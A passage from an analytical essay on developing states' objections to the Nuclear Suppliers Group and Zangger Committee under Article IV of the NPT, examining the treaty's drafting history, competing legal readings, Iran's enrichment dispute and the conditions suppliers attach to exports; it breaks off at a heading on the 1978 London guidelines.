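# Non-Aligned objections to nuclear supplier groups under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what they predict for an AI supplier club

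## The treaty, the two supplier groups and the objection in outline

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most parties renounced nuclear weapons by joining, in return for promises of cooperation in peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament.

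Nuclear technology comes from a few dozen exporting states, which agree on common export rules in two informal groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Developing states have objected to these groups since the 1970s. They argue that the groups restrict access the treaty grants, and that the buyers had no part in writing the rules. The dispute is a precedent for AI, where a few states make the most advanced chips and could coordinate their exports in much the same way.

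### What the treaty requires

Under Article IX of the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including India, which exploded its first device in 1974. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the official text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The dispute over exports concerns six of the treaty's provisions.

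Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or to help other states make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, manufacture or "otherwise acquire" such weapons.

Under Article III.1, non-nuclear-weapon states agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The treaty distinguishes "source" material, which is natural or depleted uranium and thorium, from "special fissionable" material, which is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. Some special fissionable material can be used in a bomb.

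Article III.2 bars every party from exporting nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, to "any non-nuclear-weapon State" unless the material comes under "the safeguards required by this Article". The rule therefore covers sales to states outside the treaty as well as inside it. The treaty does not list the equipment it covers, and the first supplier group was formed to draw up a list.

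The first paragraph of Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". In the second, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear equipment, materials and information, and each has a right to take part in it. Parties able to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful applications, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Governments disagree about how far either paragraph obliges a supplier to sell.

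Article VI commits each party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Diplomats commonly call the exchange between these articles a "bargain", though the treaty never uses the word. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament.

These inspections are called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none of it has gone into a weapons programme. Before the NPT, safeguards agreements covered only particular materials or plants. Since 1971, the standard form has been the comprehensive, or full-scope, agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the country. Its known weakness is that inspectors who work from a state's declarations may miss what the state has not declared. After the discovery of secret programmes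 in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's board approved a model additional protocol in 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements and that 142 of them also had an additional protocol in force. The other 40 stand to lose if suppliers start asking for one.

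### Review conferences and the Non-Aligned group

Article VIII provides for a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. These conferences are the main forum for complaints about export controls, and their procedure limits what a complaint can achieve. The draft rules for the 2026 meeting, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), allow a vote on matters of substance only after all efforts at consensus have failed. The president must then defer the vote for 48 hours and keep seeking consensus. After that, a proposal needs two thirds of the states present and voting, and that majority must include more than half of all the states taking part.

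In practice the parties work by consensus. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes this as a veto for each state. Five of the ten review conferences between 1975 and 2022 ended with an agreed outcome, counting 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely but did not adopt the usual final declaration. The 2026 conference also ended without an agreed outcome. Because the suppliers are parties to the treaty, a final document can criticise them only in words they are willing to accept.

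The two halves of the argument also go to separate committees at the conferences. Main Committee II deals with safeguards and Article III, and so with export controls, while Main Committee III deals with Article IV. Argentina spoke for the NSG in Main Committee II in 2022, and the Non-Aligned statement of May 2026 went to Main Committee III.

The Non-Aligned Movement dates from 1961, when states that wanted to join neither Cold War camp held their first summit in Belgrade. It has no constitution or permanent secretariat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page, *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, lists 121 members. Of these, India, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea's standing under the treaty is in dispute. Without these four, 117 states remain, about three in five of the treaty's parties. They form the "Group of Non-Aligned States Parties", which submits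 papers and makes statements at review conferences.

The Movement and the supplier groups overlap a little. Belarus and South Africa belong to both the Movement and the Zangger Committee. China is outside the Movement and belongs to both supplier groups, yet Maletta and colleagues judge that it has lately moved closer to the Non-Aligned criticism than any other NSG government.

### The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

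Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen actual or potential nuclear exporters met in Vienna under a Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, to settle what Article III.2 required of them, including which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared". They also wanted the same terms to apply to all sellers, so that none could win contracts by requiring less inspection. The group chose to remain informal, and its decisions have no standing in international law. Each member declares that it will apply the common understandings through its own export legislation.

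The Committee produces the trigger list. A Committee working paper for the 2026 conference, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), gives three conditions for supplying listed items: the buyer must not divert the nuclear material to explosives, safeguards must apply, and the buyer must not re-export the goods to a state outside the treaty that refuses safeguards on them. The first two conditions concern buyers outside the NPT, so for a developing state inside the treaty, the Committee's rules mainly restrict what it may later re-export.

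The NSG grew out of India's 1974 test, which showed that a state could use civilian nuclear imports to make an explosive. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They met partly to bring in sellers that had not joined the NPT. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, which have since expanded well beyond the Zangger Committee's conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) gave the current size of both bodies in a presentation at the review conference on 15 May.

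| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| First met | 1971 | 1975 |
| Members, May 2026 | 39 | 48 |
| Who may join | NPT parties able to supply items on the trigger list | Suppliers judged on several factors, among them membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty |
| What the lists cover | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | The same, plus technology and dual-use items |
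| How members decide | By consensus | By consensus |
| Legal force | None; members act through national law | None; members act through national law |

Dual-use items are goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The NSG has listed them since 1992, but the Zangger Committee cannot, because it can list only goods specially designed for nuclear work.

Developing states have objected mainly to the NSG rather than the Zangger Committee. The United Nations Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995), a background paper for that year's conference, traced the difference to the treaty text. Developing countries largely saw the Zangger list as clarifying conditions already in the NPT, but saw the NSG's London guidelines as going beyond Article III.2. Review conferences endorsed the Zangger Committee's work in 1975 and 1985, though without naming it.

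### From export application to licence

The primary coolant pump is a simple example of how a trigger list works. It moves coolant through a reactor core to carry off heat for use. Such pumps are on the trigger list, and the Zangger Committee amended the entry in 1994 to include water pumps. Suppose a manufacturer in an NSG state has an order for one from an electricity company in a developing country that belongs to the NPT.

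The manufacturer first checks its own government's control list, which follows the NSG's. The list covers the pump if it is specially designed or prepared for use in a reactor. An ordinary industrial pump would normally not be covered, even if the same power station ordered it. Governments in the NSG can still stop an unlisted item under a "catch-all" rule, agreed in 2004, if they have reason to think it may contribute to a weapons programme.

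This pump is on the list, so the manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence. The NSG has no office that could receive an application. Officials then look at the buyer's country. The listing "triggers" a demand for safeguards, so the sale may go ahead only if the nuclear material that the reactor uses or produces is under inspection. Inspectors mainly watch the fuel rather than the pump. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, the NSG asks for full-scope safeguards, which most NPT parties already have because Article III.1 requires them.

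The buyer's government then formally assures the supplier's government that nobody will use the pump for nuclear explosives and that the material will be physically protected against theft. If the buyer resells the pump, the new owner's government must give the same assurances. These rules also apply to NSG members when they import, and most do, since few have a complete fuel industry of their own.

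An exporting government may refuse a licence to a buyer that has met every written condition. Under a principle that the NSG adopted in 1994, the government must also satisfy itself that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The NSG says this is meant for rare cases in which membership of the treaty does not prove good faith. The principle leaves the exporting government a good deal of discretion.

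National governments decide whether to grant a licence. The NSG states in its own account of its work, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Maletta and colleagues describe the practice in the same terms. So if the ministry refuses a licence for the pump, the buyer's dispute is with that ministry, because in law the group has not acted.

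That answer is accurate but understates how far the members act together. They have agreed the list and the conditions in advance, so an application that one member refuses on a written condition should also fail in the other 47. For dual-use goods, a government that refuses a licence also notifies the others, and they undertake not to approve such a transfer without first consulting it. One refusal can therefore lead other members to refuse the same buyer without a group vote.

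If Pakistan had placed the order, the application would have failed because Pakistan does not meet the condition of full-scope safeguards. India does not meet it either, but in 2008 the NSG agreed to let its members sell to Indian civilian plants that are under IAEA inspection.

### The objection as five premises

On 4 May 2026 Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned group in Main Committee III. The text, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), runs to 21 paragraphs. Much of it concerns other matters, such as attacks on nuclear facilities and money for the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Neither supplier group appears in it by name; the closest phrase is "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". It is a list of positions, as such statements usually are, and the argument against the suppliers lies scattered through it. Put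 in order, that argument has five premises:

1. Article IV entitles parties to the supply of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.
2. The supplier groups add conditions that the treaty does not contain.
3. They do so without the states that receive the technology.
4. They relax the conditions for states outside the treaty.
5. All this costs developing states real access.

The conclusion is that the groups breach the bargain on which the treaty rests.

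The group reaffirms the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of what peaceful uses require, and calls on the conference to reject "any restrictions" on that exchange. It also claims for each state a sovereign right to a full national fuel cycle, which would include the enrichment and reprocessing plants that suppliers guard most closely. Near the end it refers to "obligations under article IV, paragraph 2" with regard to exports. This is the most important step in its argument, because it turns a right to take part in trade into a duty on others to sell.

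The Non-Aligned group objects to added conditions because it regards existing safeguards as sufficient proof of good conduct. It describes the IAEA as the "sole competent authority" for verifying safeguards obligations and comprehensive safeguards agreements as the universal standard. On this view, a supplier that also asks for an additional protocol is asking for more than the treaty requires. The group applies the same argument to small modular reactors, a new class of compact power plant, and warns that their arrival must not create "new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage.

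In the 2026 statement, only the words "non inclusive" refer to exclusion from the rule-making, but this is one of the oldest parts of the complaint. According to a 1995 summary by the United Nations Secretariat, developing states argued that informal groups outside the treaty's machinery were the wrong place for such decisions, especially when the recipients had no part in them. The Non-Aligned states express the same preference elsewhere in the 2026 statement, where they want rules on nuclear security to come from the IAEA and decisions on any multilateral approach to the fuel cycle to require consensus.

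The group says it is deeply concerned that some states outside the treaty have obtained material and expertise for weapons, "in particular from some nuclear-weapon States". It demands a total ban on nuclear transfers to non-parties whose facilities are not under IAEA safeguards, "without exception". It names no country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them. India and Pakistan are also members of the wider Movement.

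Of the group's claims, lost access has the least support in the statement. The group says that undue restrictions "persist" and that some "seriously hamper" developing states, but it cites no refused licence or abandoned project. "Seriously hamper" refers to "unilateral, politically motivated restrictions". Maletta and colleagues read nearly identical wording in a 2024 Non-Aligned paper as a clear reference to sanctions. If they are right, some of the harm the group describes comes from individual governments' foreign policy, and abolishing the NSG would not end it. The NSG says that few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item.

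The group concludes from these complaints that any interpretation used as a pretext to block peaceful transfers is "inconsistent with the object and purpose of the Treaty". Suppliers answer that their controls make trade possible, because a government will sell reactors more readily when it trusts that the reactors will stay in peaceful use.

The objection could still stand if one of its premises failed. If Article IV creates no entitlement to supply, the extra conditions violate no right, but it may still be unfair for suppliers to write them without the buyers. A waiver for states outside the treaty weakens the suppliers' case on any reading of Article IV, since it suggests that suppliers will drop the conditions for a large enough customer. If developing states have lost little trade, the suppliers may have breached the treaty but done little damage. The next five sections test the premises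 in turn, starting with what Article IV entitles a state to.

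## What Article IV entitles a state to

The first premise of the Non-Aligned argument is that Article IV entitles parties to the supply of nuclear technology. Legal theorists call a right to act without being stopped a liberty, and a right to have something from another person a claim. Under Article IV, a liberty would mean that other states may not forbid a party to develop the technology, while a claim would mean that someone must supply it. The Non-Aligned argument depends on a claim, since supplier groups have no power to forbid a state to build for itself.

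### Paragraph 1: the right to develop

The first paragraph of Article IV begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the inalienable right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association describes this opening as a common way for multilateral treaties to leave existing rights unchanged, and contrasts it with the direct commands of Articles I to III. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the treaty recognises a right states already held as part of their sovereignty, without granting or enlarging it. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, but a Romanian delegate took much the same view on this point in 1968, calling the right "inherent in its sovereign right to independent economic development".

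That remark comes from *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), the fullest account of the drafting. Mohamed Shaker was a member of Egypt's delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union presented their drafts. He records that the wording of paragraph 1 never changed after August 1967. "Inalienable" means that nobody can take the right away or give it up, but the word adds nothing to what the right covers.

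Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" to "without discrimination", but dropped the proposal after Canada replied that the existing phrase already meant that. "Without discrimination" appears only in paragraph 1, so on a strict reading it concerns who may develop nuclear energy and does not oblige a supplier to treat all customers alike. Chile took a broader view during the final negotiations, arguing that extra help for less developed countries was the natural way to avoid discrimination among the parties. The drafters responded with the closing words of paragraph 2, on "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas", which set no quantity or price.

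A state must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". For Shaker, this means in practice that it observes the bans on transferring and acquiring nuclear explosives. Brazil tried twice to extend the right to explosive devices for civil uses, such as excavation, and failed both times. American officials usually add Article III, on inspections, as a condition, though paragraph 1 does not mention it. This changes none of a state's duties, because Article III binds it anyway, but it does affect whether a state that breaks inspection rules loses the protection of Article IV, which is a large part of the argument over Iran.

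Paragraph 1 does not specify whether the right includes making nuclear fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a 2011 speech, Christopher Ford, a lawyer and former US official, claimed only that a narrow reading, which excludes fuel production, was "legally available". He argued that the text mentions producing "energy" but not producing fuel. He added that Mexico had failed to add a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner", and that Burma's delegate thought a promise not to make weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material.

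The American negotiating record supports the opposite reading. Goodman reports that during the talks the United States told other governments that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling enriched uranium, if both were under inspection. The Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate in 1968. Goodman treats these statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly wrote the text and decided how to respond to amendments.

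Later conferences moved further in the same direction. Sokolski (2010), in *The Untapped Potential of the NPT*, wants governments to interpret Article IV more strictly, but he acknowledges that the 2010 review conference ruled out any interpretation that would limit the right. So paragraph 1 gives a party that keeps its other obligations a fairly wide liberty, which includes enriching uranium under inspection.

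### Paragraph 2: the exchange

Paragraph 2 places obligations on the parties, and the drafters strengthened its wording with each version. The August 1967 draft gave parties only a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of "information". The January 1968 draft specified scientific and technological information. The final version, settled at the UN General Assembly that spring, added equipment and materials and the undertaking to "facilitate" the exchange.

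Nigeria had pressed for the undertaking. Its delegate argued that a right to participate meant little without a guarantee that the other side would participate too, and he wanted the duty to replace the right. The United States at first saw no need for the change and said that any such obligation had to be general. The co-authors then kept the right and added the duty. When the American delegate presented the result in May 1968, he called sharing both a right of the non-nuclear powers and "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute. This is the best evidence in the record for the Non-Aligned reading, because the chief supplier of the day accepted that paragraph 2 bound it to act.

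Italy had little coal or oil, and most of its reactors used enriched uranium, which came mainly from the United States. Its delegate proposed an additional paragraph on the supply of nuclear material and equipment, and said that states without nuclear weapons must be able to rely on that supply at all times. The proposal had wide support, including from India, Pakistan and Tanzania, but Shaker records that Italy got only the words "equipment" and "materials" added to the list of things to be exchanged.

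In the preamble of its resolution commending the treaty, the General Assembly also stated that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and equipment for peaceful purposes. Developing states can fairly cite this as an assurance given when they were deciding whether to sign, but the preamble has no binding force of its own.

The second sentence of paragraph 2 has a similar history. Mexico proposed that parties able to do so should "have the duty to contribute" to peaceful applications elsewhere. Canada feared that states would read this as an obligation to meet every request. The British delegate worried that some countries would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The drafters settled on the weaker "co-operate in contributing". Mexico itself had called its version an imperfect obligation whose practical effect would depend on the will of the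 nuclear powers. India complained that the final wording was not a binding commitment.

The words "fullest possible" limit the exchange that Article IV requires. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. His commission added that Article IV would not oblige the United States to meet all requests, or remove its discretion over the form of cooperation. The United States was a supplier with an interest in keeping its options open, but it gave these explanations publicly, and they are consistent with the failure of the stronger amendments. Still, "possible" also constrains the supplier, because a government that could safely sell a reactor and simply prefers not to has not done all that is possible.

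Paragraph 2 therefore gives each party only a general claim to the others' help with the exchange. The text specifies no item, supplier, price or date, so it does not promise a state a particular reactor from a particular country.

### The Non-Aligned, American and French readings

In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019), a working paper for a preparatory meeting, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties claims a right to a full national fuel cycle and asserts an "obligation of developed countries" to promote developing countries' legitimate need for nuclear energy. It also denies that suppliers may set some technologies apart, arguing that the treaty does not forbid any peaceful transfer on grounds of "sensitivity" and requires only that inspections cover it. The text supports the group on this point, since the word "sensitivity" appears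 nowhere in the treaty. But the absence of a ban on selling enrichment plants does not oblige suppliers to sell them.

The group's demands are more qualified than its rhetoric. It calls for the removal of restrictions "incompatible with the provisions of the Treaty", a phrase that leaves open which restrictions those are. It also favours some conditions of supply, including safeguards and, for buyers outside the treaty, a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

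Ford (2005), then a senior State Department official, gave the fullest official statement of the American reading in *NPT Article IV*, at the 2005 review conference. He read the words "fullest possible" as an acknowledgment that cooperation might be limited. In his view, the treaty compels no party to cooperate with any given state and creates "no right to receive any particular nuclear technology". He called the treaty "silent" on whether a compliant state has a right to the full fuel cycle. He concluded that export controls, the NSG's guidelines and efforts to limit the spread of enrichment were consistent with Article IV.

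Ford defended this discretion by citing Article I, which bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire weapons. He reasoned that a supplier without room to refuse could end up assisting a bomb programme. The argument is sound for the five states that Article I binds, but weaker for other NSG members, such as Germany and Japan, whose main export duty under the treaty is to insist on safeguards. If they refuse a buyer that already has full safeguards, they have to rely on the loose wording of paragraph 2.

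France took a position between the two in its working paper *Strengthening the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2004). It reaffirmed the right of all parties to civilian nuclear energy, without saying that the right stopped short of enrichment, and proposed different terms for two classes of goods. This is milder than the summary by Maletta and colleagues, who describe the French position as a right that applies only to non-sensitive items.

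France listed eight conditions for sensitive items such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, including a real energy need, an economically rational plan, an additional protocol in force and an assessment of the stability of the country and its region. In exchange, developing countries would have easier access to non-sensitive equipment, including reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, and France suggested reviewing NSG rules that were "unduly stringent" on such goods. Countries that built nuclear power stations without a full fuel cycle could also receive long-term guarantees of fuel at market prices. This was a proposal for how suppliers should behave. It would be hard to defend as an interpretation of Article IV, because nothing in the article separates sensitive from non-sensitive technology.

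### The dispute among lawyers

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has made the most developed legal case against the suppliers. He applies the standard rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Drafting history is only a supplementary aid. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty*, he argues that the treaty has three purposes of equal rank (non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament) and that the nuclear-weapon states have given the first too much weight. If that is right, a supplier cannot defend a restriction merely by showing that it helps to stop the spread of weapons.

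*Joyner on the NSG* (2011) applied this to three conditions that suppliers had imposed or proposed: an additional protocol, compliance with a full-scope safeguards agreement, and exclusive reliance on an international source of fuel. It concluded that each condition unlawfully curtailed the right in paragraph 1, but said only that suppliers had "arguably" breached the duty in paragraph 2.

Ford answered Joyner at a debate hosted by the think tank Carnegie (2011). He relied largely on the distinction between a liberty and a claim. It is one thing to have a right to do something alone, he said, and "quite another for others to be compelled to assist". In his view, Joyner had shown at most that compliant states were free to develop the technology, and had then assumed that suppliers must provide it. Ford also disputed that the three purposes rank equally. He argued that the General Assembly's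 mandate for the negotiations concerned non-proliferation and did not mention peaceful use, and that the drafters had rejected wording that would have created real rights of supply.

Ford's argument about supply is stronger than Joyner's. If refusing to sell is unlawful, the reason should lie in paragraph 2, which deals with exchange, and Joyner himself is tentative about that paragraph. But Ford does not fully answer another of Joyner's points. Private companies make many nuclear goods, and a government that refuses an export licence is stopping a sale that both buyer and seller want. That goes beyond declining to help, and it is hard to describe as facilitating exchange.

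The suppliers' best defence is that Article III.2 obliges every government to control these exports, so the treaty presupposes some licensing. Goodman adds that the United States said during the negotiations that the Article IV undertaking would not override existing export laws. Refusing a licence is therefore not a breach in itself, and whether it amounts to one depends largely on the government's reason.

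### Three cases

The readings diverge less in the abstract than when a state actually wants something. Applied to three cases, they give these results:

| Case | Non-Aligned group | United States | France, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliant party cannot buy a research reactor | The refusal conflicts with the treaty | The supplier may refuse | Suppliers should make such sales easier |
| A compliant party cannot buy enrichment equipment | The refusal conflicts with the treaty, which has no category of "sensitive" goods | The party has no right to receive it | Suppliers should sell only if all eight conditions hold |
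| Iran enriches uranium in its own plants | The right covers a full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes | Article IV does not protect a state that violates its obligations | Others should suspend cooperation until the IAEA can vouch for the programme |

Suppose that the research reactor runs on low-enriched uranium and that the buyer has all its nuclear material under inspection. If one supplier refuses, the buyer keeps its liberty under paragraph 1 and can try another seller or build the reactor itself. A single refusal does not show a breach of paragraph 2 either, because the parties hold the duty to facilitate collectively and it does not require any particular sale. But if every capable supplier refused and none gave a reason connected with weapons, the buyer could say that it had been shut out of the exchange altogether, and the suppliers would have trouble showing that they had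 facilitated anything. This is the strongest case for the Non-Aligned reading, but it would need evidence of such a pattern, and the treaty provides no tribunal to hear it.

A buyer's claim to enrichment equipment under Article IV is harder to make. Shaker describes a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in Geneva in September 1968, two months after the treaty opened for signature. Spain complained that secrecy about processing enriched uranium was contrary to the spirit of Article IV. Switzerland proposed a resolution calling for effective access to advanced technology, including enrichment methods that were still secret. It then accepted a weaker text, which invited the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time what they might be able to declassify. The states that most wanted the technology were still asking for it after the treaty was complete, which suggests they did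 not think Article IV already entitled them to it.

A refusal here violates no entitlement of the buyer, which remains free to develop enrichment itself. Most developing countries can make little use of that freedom because enrichment is expensive and difficult. The outcome also favours states that mastered the technology early. In 2005 Ford presented an American proposal to confine transfers of enrichment and reprocessing equipment to states that already had full-scale working plants. Other states would receive reliable fuel supplies if they gave up such plants. He said this would involve no discrimination. The proposal would treat two states with identical compliance records differently because one had started sooner, and developing countries can reasonably call that unequal even if it breaks no clause of Article IV.

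Iran's case concerns the liberty, since Iran enriches uranium in its own plants. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) makes this distinction, which many discussions of Iran and the supplier groups miss. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work, and in 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Iran accepted a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal, but went far beyond it after the United States left the deal. In 2025 the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again at the end of February 2026. By late April, more than 21 hours of talks in Islamabad had returned to the old disagreement over enrichment.

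Iran restated its legal position several times that spring. In a working paper of 19 March, it said governments must uphold the right "without any condition or discrimination". In May, its delegate told the review conference that the treaty sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment, according to the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), an automatic transcript. He is correct that the treaty has no ceiling; the 3.67 per cent limit came from the 2015 deal.

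He also said that the right "is not subject to any conditions", but paragraph 1 protects nuclear activity only "for peaceful purposes" and in conformity with Articles I and II. At the same meeting, the British delegate slightly overstated the opposite case when she denied any "standalone right" to enrichment. The drafting history supports her if she meant that no state can demand the technology, but not if she meant that a compliant state may not enrich.

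The effect of Iran's past violations remains in dispute. According to a US State Department brochure (2005), parties that break their non-proliferation obligations "are not entitled to the benefits" of those that keep them. Ford calls this a waiver because each state, by joining, agreed to exercise its right only in conformity with the treaty. Joyner denies that the right depends on compliance in this way. The wording of paragraph 1 favours a narrower version of Ford's view. "In conformity" describes the development of nuclear energy, so an activity directed at a weapon has no protection. It is less clear that a state that has broken the rules also loses the right to later work that is peaceful and under inspection.

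Article IV requires conformity with Articles I and II but does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. The IAEA board's 2005 finding concerned safeguards, and a safeguards breach alone does not place a programme outside Articles I and II. The United States concluded that Iran's undeclared programme was intended to produce weapons, which would violate Article II. Iran denies this and says that the agency has found no diversion of material. The legal answer thus depends largely on the programme's purpose, which Article IV provides no way to determine. Article IV also does not protect a state from the UN Security Council, whose sanctions on Iran, as Goodman points out, rested on the UN Charter.

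### When a restriction violates Article IV

The Non-Aligned states call restrictions "inconsistent" with the treaty or its purpose. Iran's Foreign Ministry goes further in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), which says that any measure meant to hamper the right, even partly, "materially breaches the Treaty". In treaty law, a material breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty. If Iran were right, a single refused licence might justify a state suspending its own promises, including the promise not to build weapons.

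The text and its history do not support that. A government would violate paragraph 1 if it treated the treaty as forbidding a compliant state to enrich uranium for peaceful use. It would arguably violate paragraph 2 if it generally blocked nuclear trade with compliant states for reasons unrelated to weapons. An ordinary refusal to sell violates neither paragraph, and the same holds for a supplier group's guidelines. A condition of sale does not breach Article IV merely because the treaty omits it, since paragraph 2 leaves the terms of exchange open. An objector has to show that the condition serves no non-proliferation purpose or keeps compliant buyers out of the exchange altogether.

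The burden of proof therefore lies with the buyer. Cameroon tried to reverse this in May 2026, proposing that any national or multilateral measure limiting the right should need a justification under the treaty's provisions, with periodic review by all the parties. At the same meeting, Canada objected to calling export controls "undue constraints" and described them as a way of carrying out the treaty. The conference did not agree on a document, so suppliers still do not have to justify a refusal to anyone else.

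## Conditions of supply that go beyond the treaty

The second premise of the Non-Aligned argument is that the supplier groups add conditions the treaty does not contain. The suppliers concede much of this. At the 2022 review conference, Argentina, speaking for the NSG, acknowledged that Article III.2 does not cover technology, such as reactor design information, or dual-use goods. The NSG controls both. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the statement alongside the groups' accounts of their rules.

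That concession does not cover every condition. Some conditions have a basis in the treaty's text, and some add no burden for a treaty member because it has already accepted full-scope safeguards. A developing member has the most reason to object to a condition that has no basis in the text and restricts what it can buy.

### What Article III.2 requires

The only condition Article III.2 places on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states is that the nuclear material involved must come under "the safeguards required by this Article". A buyer that has joined the treaty already meets this condition through Article III.1.

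The phrase "the safeguards required by this Article" in Article III.2 is ambiguous for buyers outside the treaty. The first suppliers took it to mean inspection of the material they sold and of any material that their equipment processed or produced. It could also mean full-scope inspection, as in Article III.1, which would bar parties from selling to a state that keeps some of its plants closed to inspectors. The parties evidently did not think the stricter meaning was settled, since their 1975 conference urged suppliers to strengthen their requirements by extending safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities in buyer states outside the treaty.

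The two groups have added rules on theft, copies of supplied plants and the supplier's opinion of the buyer, none of which Article III.2 covers.

| Condition | What prompted it | Effect on a treaty member with full-scope safeguards | Basis in the treaty's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974: safeguards and a no-explosives pledge from outsiders; limits on re-export | Undefined terms in Article III.2 | Applies only when it re-exports | Strong |
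| 1978: protection of nuclear material against theft | India's 1974 test | Must meet a security standard | None |
| 1978: inspection of plants copied from supplied technology | India's 1974 test | Almost none | Article III.1, for members only |
| 1978: restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing | India's test; planned sales of reprocessing plants | Suppliers may refuse it a plant | Weak |
| 1992: full-scope safeguards | Iraq; a change in French policy | None | Strong for members, ambiguous for outsiders |
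| 1992: licences for dual-use goods | Purchases by Pakistan and Iraq | Applies in full | None in Article III.2 |
| 1994: supplier must be satisfied that the sale will not aid proliferation | Doubts about some treaty members | Applies in full | Article I, for nuclear-weapon states |
| 2011: additional protocol for enrichment and reprocessing | Long dispute over sales of these technologies | Applies in full | Disputed |

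### The Zangger understandings of 1974

The Zangger Committee began meeting three years before India's test, so it was not reacting to a crisis. Its members wrote two memoranda. The first took its definition of nuclear material from the IAEA's statute. The second listed equipment under five headings: reactors, non-nuclear materials for reactors, reprocessing plants, fuel fabrication plants and equipment for separating uranium isotopes.

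The conditions attached to this list stay close to Article III.2. The article does not mention the no-explosives pledge, but treaty members have made the same promise under Article II. The limits on re-export prevent a sale to one state from becoming an uninspected sale to another.

The Committee calls changes to its list "clarifications", though many of them have lengthened it. In 1978 it added plants for making heavy water, a material used in some reactors, reasoning that heavy water itself was already listed. It added detail on enrichment by gas centrifuge in 1984 and greatly expanded the enrichment section in 1994. In 2000 it added uranium conversion, a chemical step before enrichment, after members had spent years considering whether Article III.2 covered it. Some changes have narrowed the controls, which since November 2025 have applied to heavy water exports only if they are for use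 in a reactor.

Each item on the list has to be "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, and an outside government can check an entry against those words. This is a reason to treat additions to the list as interpretation, even though they might look like new law because the article itself has not changed.

### The London guidelines of 1978

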